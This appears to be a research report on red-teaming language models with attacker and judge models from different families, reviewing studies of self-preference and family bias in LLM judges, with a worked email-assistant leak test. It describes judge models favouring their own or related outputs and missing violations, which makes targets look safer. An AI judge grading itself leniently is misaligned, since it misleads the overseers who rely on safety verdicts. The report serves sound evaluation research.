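# Using other model families to red-team and judge a language model

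## What attackers, judges and model families are

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. At first, people red-teamed language models by hand, writing prompts they thought might draw out a harmful answer. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used a second language model to write the prompts and a classifier to decide which outputs were harmful. The classifier is now often a language model too, so a single safety test can involve three models, and two or all three may come from the same developer.

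Suppose a company wants to use an email assistant that can search a mailbox, read messages and send replies. Testers first place a secret in the mailbox, such as an invented door code, and instruct the assistant never to give it to anyone outside the company. A second model then writes to the assistant and tries to get the code, while the test software records every message and action. A third model receives the record and the rule, and decides whether the assistant broke the rule. The testers repeat this hundreds of times. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the third model decides that the assistant broke the rule.

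The target is the assistant under test, which can be a model or an agent. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a mail program, as well as writing text. The attacker is the model that writes the test inputs or plays the user. The judge is the model that grades what the target did.

Working tools have the same three parts. *Inspect Petri*, an open-source testing tool from the evaluation nonprofit Meridian Labs, uses the word "auditor" for the attacker. It comes with more than 170 short scenario descriptions. The auditor turns these into conversations of up to 30 turns, and the judge scores each transcript. The tool began at Anthropic, which has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave it to Meridian Labs so that others would see its results as neutral. The user still chooses which model does the judging. The example in the documentation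 uses one Claude model as auditor, another as judge, and a GPT model as target. If the target were also a Claude model, all three would come from the same family.

In this report, a model family is a set of models from one developer that share a line of architecture, training data or post-training (the later training that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses). *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a family by a common architectural blueprint and substantially overlapping pre-training data. It distinguishes family from inheritance, where a developer fine-tunes one model into another or trains a new model on an older one's outputs. Inheritance can occur between models from different companies, so brand names don't mark the boundaries of a family exactly.

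Overlapping roles are common. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with online business software, Claude Haiku 4.5 is both attacker and judge. The eight targets are Claude Haiku 4.5 itself, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three GPT models and three Gemini models. The judge's results for itself and Sonnet 4.6 appear alongside those for the six models from other families. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) pairs a Qwen attacker with a Qwen target by default, on the grounds that an organisation's red team usually knows which model it is testing and can choose an attacker to match. That is a fair argument for attackers, but it doesn't apply to judges, because their job is to assess the record correctly.

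### Three ways of grading

A judge can choose between two answers, score a single answer, or check an answer against a list of criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-offs of the first two methods.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of targets, so eight targets make 28 pairs and twenty make 190. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, and it was the most consistent of their three judges. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer won both times. Another drawback for the email test is that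 one assistant can still win when both gave the code away.

Scoring avoids that problem because the judge sees one record at a time and gives it a number. Petri's judge scores each record from 1 to 10 on 38 built-in dimensions and writes a justification that cites particular messages. But a 6 has no fixed meaning. Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, and that they may miss small differences between two answers.

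A rubric is a list of written criteria that the judge marks one by one as met or not met. For the email assistant, the criteria might be that the reply contains the code, that the assistant sent the code to an outside address, and that the assistant told the sender it could not share the code. Meeting either of the first two counts against the target. Many safety tests reduce the rubric to a single, carefully worded verdict. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against instructions hidden in the files and web content they work with, and its judge picks one of three labels: compromised, not compromised, or refusal. Under its rubric, noticing, quoting or reasoning about the hidden text does not count as compromise; the text has to influence what the agent does. Without that rule, an assistant that quotes a suspicious email to warn its user could fail with one judge and pass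 with another.

In any of the three formats, the testers can also give the judge the right answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each graded in both orders. It passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution, and in 3 of 20 with one. In the email test, the testers would tell the judge the door code.

### Self-preference, family bias and judge severity

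Suppose four assistants each face 100 attempts in the email test, and each actually gives the code away 40 times. The judge is model A. One assistant runs on A itself, one on A-mini from the same family, and the other two on B and C, which come from other developers. This invented example separates three things that a single success rate would combine.

| Assistant runs on | Real leaks | Leaks that A reports | Miss rate |
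|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | 40 | 32 | 20% |
| A-mini | 40 | 28 | 30% |
| A | 40 | 24 | 40% |

The miss rate is the share of real violations that the judge marks as safe. For B and C it is 20%, which reflects judge severity (how strictly a judge grades all targets, whatever their family) rather than kinship. If A had missed 20% of every assistant's leaks, all four assistants would have come out at 32, which is too low by the same amount for each.

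The extra ten points for A-mini are family bias; A is more lenient towards a relative's outputs than towards equally bad outputs from elsewhere. The extra twenty points for A's own assistant are self-preference, meaning that a judge grades its own outputs more favourably than their quality warrants. Family bias can occur without self-preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had no judge grade its own text and still found extra support for candidates from the judge's family.

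Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, express the same reasoning as a ratio. They divide the rate at which a judge passes its own failures by the average rate at which it passes the failures of unrelated models, so a value of 1 means no self-preference. Model A's ratio is 40/20, or 2, and the family version of the ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. The denominator has to exclude the judge's relatives. If it included A-mini, the average would rise to 23.3% and A's ratio would fall to about 1.7, so family bias would hide part of the self-preference.

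For scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit one regression with a separate term for each effect. Leaving out the overall average and the adjustment for what kind of quality the judge is rating, it reads:

rating = δ + β × S + γ × (1 if the output is the judge's own) + λ × (1 if it comes from a relative) + error

S is the quality of the output according to an independent rater, normally a human. δ and β describe how the judge translates quality into ratings, including how severe it is. γ is self-preference and λ is family bias. In their illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other parameters are zero. The judge rates two answers with the same true quality, 0.5, one from another model and one of its own. It gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and its own answer 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. So this judge rates other models'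 work lower than the independent rater does, and its own work higher.

Testers need S, or something that serves the same purpose, to tell whether A favours itself. If they only compare A's report on itself (24 leaks) with its report on B (32 leaks), the gap may exist because A is the safer assistant. If they only compare A's verdicts on its own records with a human's, they can't tell favouritism from leniency towards every assistant. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found both shortcuts in earlier work.

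How severely a judge scores deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score school essays. Their correlations with human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Switching to a newer version of a judge from the same provider changed scores by as much as 133 points. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found that models and humans also differ systematically in severity when they rate hate speech.

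Judges differ in severity when grading safety tests as well as essays. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents on risky third-party add-ons, three judges from three developers graded the same runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was systematically more permissive than the other two. It often let a forbidden action pass because the attempt had failed, although its instructions said that attempts count. All three judges still put the same two models in the more dangerous group and the same two in the less dangerous one, as one would expect if the judges differed in severity rather than favouring particular models. Choosing a judge from another family doesn't solve this problem, because the new judge has its own level of severity and may well be laxer.

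### What a missed violation costs

A false alarm in a red-team test takes up someone's time, because they have to open the record, see that the assistant did nothing wrong and dismiss the alarm. A missed violation stays among the passed records, which few people have a reason to open, so the target looks safer than it is.

How much harm this does depends on how the number is used. Suppose the company will deploy any assistant that leaks in fewer than 30% of attempts, and B actually leaks in 35%. A judge that misses a fifth of all leaks reports 28%, so the company deploys B. This can happen even if the judge is equally lenient with every assistant and doesn't favour B. In Sunkavalli's essays, the judge was too harsh instead. The worst-case share of false fails at a pass mark was 56%, and calibrating the judge against human-scored essays reduced it to 10%.

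A judge that is equally lenient towards every model distorts a comparison less than one that is more lenient towards itself. If model A leaks in 40% of attempts and model B in 35%, a judge that misses a fifth of each model's leaks reports 32% and 28%, which correctly ranks B as safer. If A is the judge, with the miss rates from the table, it reports 24% for itself and 28% for B, which wrongly ranks A as safer. The closer the two models' true leak rates are, the less bias it takes to reverse their order.

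An evaluation can also miss violations because the attacker never finds the message that makes the assistant leak. The transcript then contains no violation, and even an accurate judge will pass it. Ignoring false alarms, the reported success rate is the share of attempts that end in a violation, which depends on the attacker, multiplied by the share of violations that the judge catches. If a better attacker would have got the code in 40% of attempts, but this one gets it in 30% and the judge misses 40% of those violations, the reported rate is 18%. The worry about same-family attackers is that they share blind spots with the target and so trigger fewer violations. This conjecture is separate from the one about judges and needs its own evidence.

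### Where the concern comes from

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave the problem its first widely used name, "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology that they used for a judge's possible tendency to favour its own answers. They compared the win rates that model judges awarded with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans did and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Both of the self-favouring judges also favoured some other models. Because they had little data and the differences were small, Zheng and colleagues could not say whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled experiment is hard because one can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

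In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 write and grade news summaries. All three models disproportionately favoured their own. GPT-4 could also tell its summaries from those of humans and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to get better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference rose and fell with that ability. They note that the correlation alone does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

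In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared models' judgements with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. Three of the eight had a negative gap, meaning they underrated their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues suspected that familiarity was the cause. In the models they could inspect, judges gave higher marks to text with low perplexity (text the model can easily predict), mostly regardless of its source. If familiarity is the cause, self-preference is the extreme case of a bias that should extend in some degree to other models in the judge's family, since their text should also be fairly easy for the judge to predict.

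All of these models are long out of date, so their results are weak evidence about current judges. The suspicion remains, and it has led to two remedies.

### Two remedies

One option is to choose an attacker and a judge from model families other than the target's. This directly addresses self-preference and family bias, and it takes little effort where a tool lets the user set each role separately. It does not correct for how severely the judge grades, or for any errors that models from different developers share.

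The other is to use a program instead of a model for the verdict wherever possible. In the email test, a few lines of code can search every outgoing message for the door code and return the same answer each time. The idea is as old as automated red-teaming. One possible grader in the 2022 proposal was a Python function that looks for a social security number in the output. *INFUSE* uses both methods on every run. A program inspects the state of the test machine before it shuts down, and a judge reads the record. Averaged over the benchmark, the program counted 15.4% of attacks as successful and the judge 19.6%. The judge was stricter than the program here, so a gap between the two doesn't always mean that the judge was lenient. A program finds only what its author thought to look for, so a simple search would miss the door code if the assistant spelled it out in words.

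Precise criteria are not enough to stop models from favouring their own output when they judge it. Pombal and colleagues tested judges on criteria that leave no room for taste, such as whether a piece of code passes a given unit test. Most judges were still more likely to mark a failing output as a pass when they had produced it themselves.

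## Whether judges favour their own family in general grading

Suppose a judge from the Qwen family compares pairs of answers and prefers the one from another Qwen model 62% of the time. The judge may favour its own family, or the Qwen answers may be better. Any study of family bias has to separate these two explanations, and much of the disagreement about the size of the bias comes from researchers trying to do so in different ways. Most of their evidence comes from ordinary grading of chat answers, code and medical advice, rather than from red-teaming.

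### Comparing judges instead of candidates

Awuni and colleagues had four families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) grade one another on 194 prompts. The families were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no judge graded its own text. The four families' answers to each prompt make six pairs, and a judge from each family saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

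An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the two orders produced different winners. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers. The two scores in each pair add up to 1, so a judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

A simple way to measure a judge's bias is to compare its support for its own family with its average support for the others. Each judge's support across the four families sums to 2. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was 0.620, so its support for the other three averaged (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge's support was 0.497 for Yi and averaged 0.501 for the others. On this measure, the Qwen judge is heavily biased towards its own family and the Yi judge shows no bias.

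But Qwen's answers were also the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. To see how that gets into the measure, write judge j's support for family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + q(c) + g(j, c)

Here q(c) is how far above or below 0.5 the average judge places family c, and g(j, c) is how much higher or lower judge j places it than the average judge does. The q's sum to zero across the four families, and the g's sum to zero both across the families that one judge grades and across the judges that grade one family. The bias of judge f towards its own family is g(f, f).

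Judge f places its own family q(f) + g(f, f) above 0.5. Since everything adds up to zero, it places the other three families, on average, a third of that amount below 0.5. So the gap between candidates is

4/3 × (q(f) + g(f, f))

and quality and bias are stuck together, however much data one collects. Now keep the candidate family fixed and compare the judges. All four judges' figures for family f contain the same q(f), so it cancels, and the gap between judge f and the other three is

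4/3 × g(f, f)

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average support for the other three families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Gap between candidates | 0.160 | −0.004 |
| Average support from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Gap between judges | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased. Judges from other families also rated Qwen's answers highly, though not as highly as the Qwen judge did. They rated Yi's answers poorly, and the Yi judge's favouritism raised those scores to about average, which hid the bias. Across the four families, the gap between candidates correlated at 0.95 with candidate strength, so it mostly measured quality.

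By the corrected measure, every family got more support from its own judge than from the others. The difference was 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama, averaging 6.7.

However, the three judges used for comparison also have favourites. When a Gemma judge favours Gemma, some of the extra support comes at Qwen's expense. Measured against the average of all four judges, which is 0.563 for Qwen's answers, the Qwen judge adds 5.7 points instead of 7.6. When several models are compared, switching to a judge from another family moves the bias rather than removing it if that family is also among the candidates.

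### How far to trust the lift

Comparing judges controls for a family's average quality, but a judge might still be better than outsiders at spotting which of its relatives' answers are good. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. The two annotators whose labels they kept agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 had complete verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 1.45 times higher if the answer came from its own family, and 1.47 times higher once the regression included the human verdict. The figure should have shrunk if judges favoured their relatives' answers because humans preferred them too.

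The check is weaker than the unchanged figure makes it look. The annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, and controlling for a noisy measure of quality never removes all of quality's effect from a regression. The four judges together matched the agreed human labels 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common label. The check could therefore have missed small differences in quality.

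The family effect did shrink when Awuni and colleagues added the predictability of the text to the regression. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, token by token, as text from elsewhere. Controlling for this cut the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The researchers rightly don't treat that 61% as the share of the bias caused by familiarity, since whatever makes an answer easy for a judge to predict may also make the judge agree with it.

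The judges were inconsistent. In 55.4% of cases, a judge picked different winners when it saw the same pair in the two orders. Random variation alone can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. Gemma reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a judge that picks whichever answer comes first about 88% of the time. Each reversal counts as half a point for each answer, so any family preference in it disappears from the average. On the pairs where the judge picked the same winner both times, the lift was 21.1 points. That figure comes from a lopsided selection, with far more Qwen verdicts than Gemma ones, and Awuni and colleagues don't offer it as a correction, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on how one treats unstable verdicts.

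The own-family lift was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Rerunning the smaller judges at full numerical precision gave a lift of 6.6 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge cut the lift to 3.7 points, so a good part of it came from that judge.

When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family. Favouritism does not explain all of that difference, because almost any change to a panel alters some outcomes. Dropping one family from an otherwise balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of them.

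All four model families date from 2024, and none of the judges had more than 72 billion parameters. The prompts were open-ended and in English, and none tested code or mathematics with a known right answer. The study is good evidence that family bias exists and that the usual way of measuring it is wrong, but it gives little indication of how large the bias is in current judges.

### Failures that a program can verify

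When a program can check whether an answer meets a criterion, there is no need to estimate the answer's quality. Pombal and colleagues used such criteria to test twelve models from five families. Each model wrote answers and judged the answers from all twelve. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as "use no commas", a program checks whether the answer complied. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the criteria are 5,685 unit tests, and the judge must decide whether a piece of code passes each one.

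The overestimation ratio, calculated earlier for model A, is the rate at which a judge passes its own real failures divided by the rate at which it passes those of unrelated models. The family version uses the failures of the judge's relatives instead of its own. A ratio below 1 means the judge is harder on itself or its relatives. The table below shows the results for the largest judge in each family, with HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in the last column.

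| Judge | IFEval: self / family | LiveCodeBench: self / family | HealthBench: self / family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 / 1.03 | 1.03 / 1.04 | 1.10 / 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 / 1.11 | 1.34 / 1.20 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 / 1.18 | 0.83 / 1.18 | 1.12 / 1.06 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 / 1.16 | 20.15 / 11.91 | 1.54 / 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 / 1.10 | 1.78 / 1.62 | 0.93 / 0.89 |

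The code results are the clearest sign of family bias. Eleven of the twelve judges had a family ratio above 1, all with 95% intervals that excluded 1. On IFEval, all twelve family ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance.

A ratio close to 1 can also hide a bias if the judge passes nearly every failure, because the ratio then has little room to rise. On IFEval, Gemma 3 27B passed 94 of its own 99 failures and 88% of unrelated models' failures. If it had passed all 99, its ratio would still have been only 1.14.

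GPT-5's ratio of 20 has the opposite explanation, as the rates behind it show.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 396 of 1,042 (38.0%) | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2,300 of 2,905 (79.2%) | 67.8% | 1.2 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same share of their own failures. GPT-5's ratio is larger because it almost never missed other models' failures, so its own miss rate is divided by a very small number. It was the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It wrongly passed 128 of its own failures, which would add 2.3 points to its score on the 5,685 tests. For an unrelated model, it wrongly passed about 25 on average, which would add 0.4 points. This two-point advantage can decide a close comparison,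 but it is much smaller than "20 times" suggests.

The number is also less certain than its interval of 16.6 to 24.6 suggests, because Pombal and colleagues calculated the interval as if the verdicts were independent. A program based on a misreading of the problem can fail many tests at once, and a judge that misses the error may pass them all, so the 128 wrong passes could come from a fairly small number of bad programs. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes out of 32 failures, and its interval is 0.48 to 2.53.

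Pombal and colleagues found that the better a model was at coding, the harder its failures were for judges to classify. This could explain why a strong model passes more of its own failures, so they compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass them as Qwen 3 235B's. These comparisons use about 210 and 250 tests, and their intervals are wide but well above 1.

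Letting the judge think for longer didn't reduce self-preference. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The format of the question mattered more. The open-weight judges showed markedly more self-preference when they compared two answers than when they checked criteria.

### When the yardstick is itself a vote

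HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for medical conversations, and no program can check them. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family, as the right answer. Five of the twelve judges, including both Llama and both Claude models, scored below 1 for their own outputs, meaning they were harder on them. The Llama judges were also clearly harder on other Llama models.

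Using a vote as the reference is a problem here because the judge being tested, or a model from its family, helped decide it. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00, apparently unbiased, to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The Llama and Claude judges stayed below 1, so their results don't seem to be an artefact of the vote, and it would be wrong to say that every judge favours its own family.

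Pombal and colleagues also calculated how much the bias changes final scores, after subtracting each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9.

Gemma judges overrate other Gemma models, especially Gemma 3 4B, and this has been interpreted as family bias. That interpretation is less convincing when judges are compared on Gemma 3 4B alone. Gemma 3 27B gave it 4.4 extra points, but Qwen 3 30B gave it 4.9 and Qwen 3 4B 4.1. Several mid-sized judges evidently overrate this model, regardless of which family they belong to.

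GPT-5 also favoured itself without favouring its relative. It scored GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points below its usual level, even though its family ratio on the same benchmark was 1.37. Both results can hold because the ratio counts only failures wrongly passed, while the score also counts good work wrongly failed and gives some criteria more weight than others. The score is therefore the better measure for ranking models, and the ratio and the rates behind it are better for finding out how many violations a judge misses.

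Judges favoured their own output more on some types of criteria than on others. This bias was slightly stronger, by about 8% in the odds, for criteria that describe something bad. The estimated effect was much larger for criteria about communication, at about 6.5 times the odds, but the interval was so wide that the true effect could be close to zero.

### What a five-family panel changed

Pombal and colleagues then combined the largest judge from each family by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs it fell from 1.78 to 1.29, for Llama 4 Maverick's from 1.34 to 0.48, and for Gemma 3 27B's from 1.03 to 0.41. The ratio for Qwen 3 235B didn't clearly change. On IFEval, the differences were small and none was distinguishable from chance, and the panel was at least as accurate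 as its members.

GPT-5 has one vote in five, so it can pass its own failures only if at least two unrelated judges agree. The panel ratio of 4.2 therefore suggests that judges from other families also miss GPT-5's mistakes, just as 0.41 suggests that they miss comparatively few of Gemma's. If so, some of the original 20 must come from difficulty rather than favouritism, which fits the smaller ratios on tests that both models failed. On tests that every model had failed, the five judges also agreed with one another more than chance would predict, which means that they tended to pass the same bad code.

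Pombal and colleagues credit the reduction in bias mainly to the inclusion of high-quality judges, and less to family diversity. Their supporting analysis doesn't show this, because it doesn't use the panels' combined votes. For all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, it relates the average of the members' individual ratios to the panel's size, its number of families and its members' average accuracy.

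The coefficient for accuracy is also positive on both benchmarks, meaning that panels of more accurate judges contained judges with higher ratios. This is as expected, since GPT-5 is the most accurate judge on the coding tests. The number of families had a tiny positive coefficient on IFEval and no clear one on LiveCodeBench. Settling the question would require calculating the ratio of each panel's majority verdict and seeing which panels have the lowest. Until then, the result to rely on is that this particular panel reduced most of the ratios on code but left GPT-5's well above 1.

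### Human ratings as the yardstick

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to control for answer quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The nine models then judged all the answers on the same scales. The regression described earlier estimated how much each judge added to the scores of its own answers and those of other models in its family.

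GPT and Claude judges overrated models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both the older Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the bias wasn't limited to the latest models. The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated their own answers, while the older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mostly on faithfulness to the source text.

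The effects were small in absolute terms. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and the top models' self-preference was around 0.02. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could change which of them ranked first.

The measure of quality is again the weak point. If human ratings are imprecise, the regression corrects for only part of the difference in quality, and the rest is counted as self-preference or family bias. Strong models then appear to overrate their own answers, and weak models to underrate theirs. The results partly fit this pattern, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appearing to overrate their own answers and Llama 3 8B, one of the two weakest models, appearing to underrate its own. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time because most answers were good, but their agreement corrected for chance averaged only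 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from model judges whose family they had removed from the comparison. They also still found family bias in GPT and Claude judges after leaving out the two weakest models and after adjusting for length. These checks support the study's findings but don't address the age of its models, which are older than those in Pombal and colleagues' study.

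Llama judges showed the least sign of family bias across the three studies. They had the smallest lift when Awuni and colleagues compared judges, no family bias when measured against human ratings, and ratios below 1 on medical criteria. Even so, both Llama 4 judges passed their relatives' failing code about 20% more readily than unrelated models' code. Claude judges favoured relatives on chat answers and code but graded them slightly harshly in medicine. A family's bias seems to vary by task, so it has to be measured on the task at hand.

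### How much of it is confusion

When a judge gets a mathematics problem wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and another model's correct one, its vote may be little better than a random guess, so it would pick its own answer about half the time. A study that counts how often judges prefer their own wrong answers would report strong self-preference, even though this judge would have chosen another model's wrong answer just as often.

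Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and looked for a stand-in, a third model whose answer was also worse than the rival's. The judge then compared the stand-in's answer with the same rival answer. What counts as self-preference is the excess:

excess = probability of voting for its own worse answer − probability of voting for the stand-in's worse answer

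They applied it to four earlier experiments, covering nine datasets, 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Llama 3.1 8B is typical of the smaller judges. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave the stand-ins. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers a 30.6% chance of winning, 5.1 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

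*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. About half of the findings remained statistically significant (51%; 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the detailed results). The 89.6% is easy to misread because the paper's summaries explain it differently. The lay summary on the conference's website describes it as the share of reported instances with no sign of self-preference, which is hard to reconcile with half of the findings remaining significant. The body of the final version describes it as an average reduction, which fits the individual results much better.

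The remaining self-preference was concentrated in particular models and tasks. Qwen 2.5 72B still had an excess of 20.0 points on mathematics, 19.3 on general knowledge and 10.3 on code. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 on general knowledge. All six results on translation and truthfulness stayed significant. Bias tended to persist more in the larger models, which are the ones people choose as judges. The finding that "90% of it is noise" therefore doesn't justify letting a strong model grade itself.

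The control works only if the stand-ins' answers are about as good as the judge's own. This is harder to ensure for news summaries than for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, because two summaries can both be worse than a third and still differ a lot in quality. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 preferred the stand-ins' work to its own by 17.8 points. Its stand-ins included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, both much newer models, and may have written better summaries. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their stand-ins had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85, but they acknowledge that the match is harder to guarantee on subjective tasks.

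Roytburg and colleagues studied self-preference, so their work bears on family bias only indirectly. Some of the stand-ins came from the judge's own family. If judges favoured models from their family as much as themselves, those stand-ins would have hidden part of the bias, and removing them should have made the excess noticeably larger. Roytburg and colleagues removed them, and the results barely changed. This hints that the judges treated models from their own family much like models from other families, though it depends on how many of the stand-ins came from the judge's family.

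Confusion alone doesn't explain the lift that Awuni and colleagues found. All the judges saw the same pairs, and a confused judge should drift towards an even split or whichever answer comes first, not towards its relatives. A shared mistake might explain it, because a judge may well be convinced by a relative's answer that contains the error it would have made itself. GPT-5's results on code also hold up in a comparison close to Roytburg and colleagues' control, since Pombal and colleagues compared wrong passes on tests that both models had failed.

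For someone who only needs correct verdicts, the reason a judge passes a bad answer matters mainly because it affects the remedy. A judge from another family can help if the cause is favouritism or a mistake the judge shares with the model it is grading. It won't help with confusion unless it is also better at the task or is given the right answer.

### Blind judging and labels

Most of these judges have since been replaced by newer models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, eight of which came out in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment also removed writing style as a factor by having the models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Each model made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients. The judges then scored all 300 selections from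 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge liked its selections too, so, as with Qwen, the gap may partly reflect their quality. The regression that Chae and colleagues used deals with this problem in a similar way, by giving each judge its own severity and each model's selections their own quality. With all ten judges included, 0.18 points of self-preference remained. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for each quality they rated, so they barely distinguished between selections. Without these two judges, self-preference was 0.003 points.

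Because an effect that disappears when two judges are dropped is somewhat suspect, Chae and colleagues kept all ten and let the amount of self-preference vary from judge to judge. The average was again indistinguishable from zero, but the judges differed considerably. An average near zero is reassuring for a large panel, but less so for a tester with a single judge, who needs to know that judge's self-preference.

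The experiment also leaves out much of what might cause the bias in practice. The models' selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could name the model behind one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. But the models were selecting sentences they hadn't written, so the selections had none of the phrasing that might make an answer from the same family seem familiar. The result shows that current models don't generally overrate their own choices, but not that they judge their own prose or code fairly. The experiment also didn't test family bias.

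In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection for the judges as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", without naming any models. Some labels were false. The same material scored 0.43 points higher under the first label than under the second, and who had really made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. Most both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others.

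The effect reappeared, at about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, when the same judges gave overall ratings to full research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. It varied across the qualities being rated, and proposals with the "own" label scored slightly lower on feasibility. Chae and colleagues didn't test subtler clues to authorship, such as a model's habitual phrasing. Removing explicit clues from a record before a judge sees it takes almost no effort and is a sensible precaution whichever family the judge comes from.

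## Whether the favouritism appears in safety and red-team grading

A judge has less room for taste when deciding whether a target broke a rule than when choosing the better of two answers. An agent's record is also mostly commands and tool output, so if judges favour text that they find familiar, they would find less of it there than in an essay or a chat answer.

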